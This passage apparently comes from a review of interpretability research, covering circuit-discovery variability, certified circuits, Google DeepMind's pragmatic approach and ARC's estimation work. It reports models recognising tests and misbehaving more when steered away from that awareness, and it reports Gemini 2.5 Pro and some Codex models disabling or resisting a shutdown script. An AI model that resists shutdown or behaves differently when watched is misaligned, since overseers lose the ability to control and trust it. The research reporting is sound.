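Another response is that different circuits may be harmless variants of one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion learned numbers. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers sorted the vocabulary into four bands by how common each word or word fragment was in the training data, and added a mixed condition. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each model, which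 gave 75 circuits.

The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare words were larger. But connections that appeared in only one band's circuit also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activations between bands without disrupting the behaviour. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained six small transformers to follow two rules using different parts for each, and the tests detected the difference.

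This is good evidence that two different diagrams can describe the same mechanism. It helps less with *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, where some of the competing explanations describe different algorithms, because showing that circuits are interchangeable doesn't show which algorithm they carry out. Bayat Makou and colleagues also didn't look for differences at particular positions in the text or among features inside a part.

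They recommend running the search several times and keeping only the connections that most runs select. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea to provide a guarantee. They repeatedly delete a random share of the example inputs, run any existing search on what remains, and count how often it selects each part. A part is in the circuit if the search selects it in more than a fraction τ of runs, and out if the search omits it that often. Otherwise the method makes no decision about it.

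If each example has a probability p of deletion, these decisions stay the same after up to

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

examples have been added, removed or replaced. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. Because the method estimates the selection rates from a finite number of runs, the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty.

This method works on GPT-2 Small because it needs no verifier. The resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer parts than ordinary ones, and image circuits were up to 56% more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. A circuit for recognising crocodiles kept neurons that responded to teeth and left out one that responded to birds. But the guarantee covers only changes to the examples, so it doesn't show that the circuit is faithful or that another search method would find the same one.

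Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from toy models, and suggest that people may not need a unique explanation if the one they have lets them predict and control the network. That seems reasonable for an engineer who can test each circuit before using it. It seems less reasonable when a company files a circuit as evidence about its model. *Explanation Multiplicity* examines this case and concludes that such evidence doesn't hold up under defensible changes to the analysis, so an equally careful analyst could have filed a different circuit.

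## Should research on model internals aim at full understanding or at usable results?

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind used to aim at reverse-engineering networks, which means recovering the whole algorithm that a network has learned. It now judges its research by whether the results are useful. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains the change and recommends that more researchers make it.

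### Proxy tasks

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind wants to make future, much more capable AI systems safe, but nobody can experiment on those systems yet. His talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) describes how the team chooses its work. Researchers first pick a distant goal, such as keeping future models from noticing when someone is testing them. They then pick a *proxy task*, an objective task on today's models whose results should track progress towards that goal. To check the choice, the team suggests asking whether success at the task would really convince you that you were closer to the goal.

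Nanda's main example is Anthropic's work on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's tests before release, the model misbehaved 0% of the time. But it had become much better at recognising tests, so this result showed little about how it would behave elsewhere. The researchers recorded the model's activations on prompts that described a test and on prompts that described a real user. They then subtracted the difference between the two, called a *steering vector*, from the model's activations during the tests. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

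Nobody had to understand how the model recognises a test, but the 8% figure is uncertain. The vector may also contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the behaviour it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but lists it as something to check. Knowing what the vector contains would help, so deeper understanding would be useful even in the pragmatists' best example.

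The team's own experience with sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activity as a combination of a few features, did more to change its mind. The team spent most of 2024 on them. For the first half of the year, it tried to make them reproduce the activity more accurately with fewer features at a time. The results improved, but nobody could say how accurate the autoencoders needed to be, or for what purpose. Nanda doubts that the team learned much in those months.

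The team learned more from proxy tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would work better than an ordinary one on unfamiliar kinds of data, but this was mostly false. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, sparse autoencoders did worse than steering vectors and linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's activations. Sparse autoencoders did well when researchers didn't know what they were looking for, for example at uncovering a goal hidden in a model. Because of these results, the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

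### Trying the simple method first

Google DeepMind advises researchers to start with the easiest method that might work, even if it doesn't involve examining the model's internals. Its example is an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems on a computer. The model was told that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown, and it had access to the shutdown script. It sometimes disabled the script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

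Confusion seems to explain this behavior, although it looks like a model protecting itself. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, and it seemed confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. That result is better evidence than the written reasoning, which often omits what determined an answer. The explanation may not carry over to other models: the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

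Researchers who work on proxy tasks risk getting good at the proxy and nothing else. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could score perfectly on a test full of such admissions and miss every model that lies without announcing it. The essay recommends that researchers keep looking for ways that success at the task could fail to serve the goal, and change the task when that happens.

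### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, still wants to understand networks completely. Gao argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is happening, especially when outside behaviour can't distinguish between two hypotheses, as with the two lending programs that make identical decisions by different steps. Gao also thinks the field has made plenty of progress, and cites circuits that have become simpler and more rigorously faithful, some of them from OpenAI's work on networks in which training keeps most of the weights at zero.

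Other critics object to asking for a practical payoff in advance. They argue that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. Google DeepMind concedes that this might be right and reports disagreement about it within the team. It replies that researchers like curiosity-driven work and already do too much of it. It recommends that they explore freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task on which their discovery makes a difference.

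Two weeks is very short for basic science. The essay's evidence is also more mixed than its advice. The Anthropic team behind the Sonnet result, the best-known success of pragmatic interpretability, mostly follows its curiosity until it works out what is happening. According to Google DeepMind, the team finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much. But Google DeepMind argues that the team is unusually good at this kind of work and that most readers shouldn't expect to match it.

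*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a different objection, to how the pragmatic approach decides which research continues. That approach compares the results of studying a model's internals with those of simpler methods that take less effort. Projects that beat the simpler methods continue and the others stop, whether or not they taught anyone how the model works. A field that selected its methods this way could end up with tools that do well on known tasks, without knowing which of them will work on the next model. This is a reasonable worry, but the critics haven't shown that methods based on fuller understanding transfer better. Google DeepMind looked for an advantage of this kind when it tested sparse autoencoders on unfamiliar data, and mostly didn't find one.

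Understanding has had some practical results. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several improvements to AI models that came from it. For example, the discovery of *induction heads*, parts of a language model that continue a repeated sequence, led to better designs for another type of network. These discoveries gave only partial understanding, however, so Google DeepMind could cite them in support of its own position. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* makes the stronger claim that engineers can make the most advanced systems understandable, but Goodfire is a company with a commercial interest in that claim.

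More recent results haven't settled the argument. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes training language models to answer questions about their own activations in plain words. The researchers tested them on what is in effect a proxy task: uncovering misbehaviour that extra training had introduced. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace a similar tool's descriptions to specific parts of an activation, and that the tool can describe thoughts the model never had. Anani and colleagues' certified circuits and Ladner and Althoff's guaranteed limits are more rigorous, but the language model they cover is GPT-2, from 2019, while the pragmatic work covers models that people use.

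### Explanations for an algorithm to read

Both camps want people to learn something about the model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, has dropped this requirement. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation is a text in a formal language that may be as long as the network and just as unreadable. An algorithm uses it to estimate the network's average output.

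An average can measure something as important as the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a detector assigns 1 to a model's catastrophic outputs and 0 to all others. The detector's average output is then the probability that the model causes a catastrophe. The usual way to estimate an average is sampling, or running the model on random inputs and averaging the results. But if the model causes a catastrophe on one input in a billion, a million samples will almost certainly contain none.

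ARC's example shows how an explanation could help. Suppose the detector gives 1 only if three conditions all hold, that each holds for one input in a million, and that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one such case. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each of the three conditions separately. About a million runs per condition would give only a rough estimate, since they would contain about one hit. With 100 million runs per condition, the estimate would typically be within about 20%, and the total would still be a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸ runs.

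Multiplying the three probabilities is valid only if the conditions are independent. If the same rare inputs trigger all three, the probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the product. The three separate estimates would be the same in either case, so the explanation has to get the structure right, which is why ARC needs more than a list of parts.

### The matching sampling principle

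ARC believes that such explanations always exist, and calls this belief the *matching sampling principle*. Write M_θ for a network with learned numbers θ, x for a random input and π for an explanation. The tolerance ε sets how accurate the estimate must be. In ARC's first version, every network architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π, no longer than a fixed multiple of θ, such that for every ε:

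1. G runs in time O(Time(M_θ) / ε²).
2. (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)].
3. G is "mechanistic".

Here E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance, a measure of how much the output varies between inputs. The two bounds describe what sampling achieves with 1/ε² runs of the network. With ε = 0.1, for example, sampling runs the lending model 100 times. The model approves 3/8 of applicants, so its variance is 3/8 × 5/8 = 15/64, and the allowed squared error is a hundredth of that. The estimated approval rate is typically off by about 0.05. G must be at least as accurate in about the same amount of time.

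G can do better for the lending model. If the three features are independent and each is equally likely to be yes or no, half of all applicants have an income and three quarters have collateral or a guarantor. G can therefore calculate the approval rate from the formula, as ½ × ¾ = 3/8, without considering any individual applicants.

To argue that this should be possible for every network, ARC uses a hypothetical circuit with 100 yes-or-no inputs that outputs 1 on 49% of input combinations, when a simple calculation predicts 50%. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. ARC argues that a difference too large to be chance must have a cause in the circuit's structure. Perhaps only the first ten inputs affect the output, and the circuit outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then needs to include only the fact that the other 90 inputs don't matter, and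 G can compute the exact answer by trying all 1,024 combinations.

The same example shows why ARC requires G only to match sampling. If G has time to evaluate only 512 of the combinations, it has to treat the rest as evenly split, and its error will be only somewhat lower than sampling's. ARC expects much larger gains for trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

Without the third condition, that the estimator be "mechanistic", the principle would be trivial, because sampling already meets the time bound and, on average, the error bound. ARC has no formal definition of the term. Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces the average from the network's structure and never assumes that inputs it hasn't checked behave like those it has. Suppose a network has 20 yes-or-no inputs, a rough calculation predicts an average output of 0, and the network then outputs 1 on all 100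 inputs that G checks. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it keeps the predicted 0 for the other million or so inputs until the network's structure provides a reason to change it.

This is a strange way to estimate an ordinary average, but it makes more sense for a model that might behave well on every input anyone tries and badly on others. If the network outputs 1 every time, ARC thinks there is a short explanation for this, and G may return 1 once it has that explanation.

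*Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, presents the principle as a potential formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. It can't serve as one until somebody defines the term in the third condition, so for now people have to use their judgement. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, written for a contest on estimation methods, say that ARC prefers mechanistic entries and will award the prizes at its own discretion.

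### When the explanation contains the answer

The first version also has a flaw, which ARC itself points out. The explanation π could simply state the network's average output. G could then read out that number, and π would meet the time and error bounds without explaining anything. Philosophers of science would recognise the problem of a definition that admits non-explanations.

ARC repairs this by asking many questions instead of one. The network now takes two inputs, a context c and the ordinary input x. G receives a random context and must estimate the average over x for that context. Its error must satisfy

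E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]],

where E_c is the average over contexts and the time limit is the same as before.

For example, a lender's network might take a 100-bit description of the economy as input along with each application. G must then estimate the approval rate for an economy drawn at random. π can't be much longer than the network, so it can't list the approval rate for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible economies and has to contain something that works for economies in general. The repair works only if there are many contexts, because with two, boom and recession, π could still list both approval rates.

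An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC also states a version in which a second algorithm builds π while the network trains. This algorithm may take about as much time as the training itself. If it took as long, explaining a model would double the computation needed to make it, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

### Results on random networks

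ARC has tested the idea mainly on networks whose weights are random because nobody has trained them yet. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the average output of plain layered networks without running them on any input. Their algorithm describes how the activations in each layer are distributed, using statistics called *cumulants*. First-order cumulants are the averages, and second-order cumulants show how much activations vary, separately and together. Higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm has four steps:

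1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known because the inputs follow a bell curve.
2. Calculate how the layer's weights change them.
3. Estimate how the layer's non-linear units change them.
4. Repeat for each layer, and read off the average at the end.

The average alone isn't enough because the units are non-linear. A typical unit passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. If its input follows a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1, its average output is about 0.40. If the input is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability, the input's average and variance are the same, but the average output is 0.5. An algorithm that ignored the higher orders would treat these two cases alike.

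For a network with n units per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to only n/ε² for the same order of error, if ε is small enough and the number of layers is fixed. The proof covers the average over random weights and assumes the units compute polynomials. In experiments with the more common units described above, the advantage over sampling depended heavily on depth. The table also includes results from a public contest that ARC ran with the platform AIcrowd in 2026.

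| Units per layer | Layers | Comparison with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 256 | 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 256 | 8 | Worse once the algorithm tracks fourth-order cumulants |
| 256 | 32 | The best contest entries tended to be variations on sampling |
| 1,024 | 16 | About 200 times better, according to one contestant |

The result for 32 layers comes from AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, which says the organisers then chose wider, shallower networks to make methods like ARC's more competitive. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published entries, reports that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32. The contest therefore confirms the theory that such methods do better on wider networks and worse on deeper ones. Wu and colleagues list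 very deep networks among their open problems.

The figure for 16 layers comes from *Everything we tried*, by the contestant 504aldo. The write-up also includes a practical example of giving up human comprehension. 504aldo directed an AI model that wrote all the code. One improvement estimated most of the fourth-order information from the second-order information, using a single number per layer. It halved the error without extra computation, and 504aldo says that why it works is an open question.

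The method did particularly well on rare events, which are ARC's main interest. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues gave it about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples would take. It estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, whereas that many samples would usually contain no such event. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has yet optimised the code.

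An algorithm that beats sampling outright is useful however "mechanistic" is defined. But these results are an odd test of a theory of explanation, because random weights have no learned structure to explain and ARC's algorithm took no explanation as input. The experiments show that the estimator can work, but they don't establish whether useful explanations exist.

### Structure in trained networks

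ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the programme to a mathematical proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, since every network starts with random weights. The inductive step, which is still missing, is to update the explanation as training changes those weights. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the current algorithm leaves those out. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, and the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their accuracy guarantees cover random networks but not partly trained ones.

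In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and only the last set of weights trained, but it hadn't solved even that case. In a later personal overview, ARC's Mike Winer admits that the researchers don't fully understand any non-trivial problem about learned structure, and writes that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". ARC also hopes to detect when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reasons, but Winer writes that nobody has turned this hope into a precise conjecture.

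There is a theoretical reason to expect that networks will be hard to explain from their finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. Most outside researchers could not use this method because they have only the finished weights.

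Compact proofs ran into a related difficulty, because they had to allow for the worst combination of many small irregularities in a network. ARC's standard avoids this difficulty by asking only for a good estimate, so an estimator may treat the irregularities as unrelated until it is given an explanation of how they are related. But a wrong explanation can go unnoticed, because ARC doesn't require the estimator to check the explanation π and relies instead on the algorithm that produced π being accurate on average. Someone who had only the estimate "one in 10¹⁸" couldn't tell whether the three conditions were independent.
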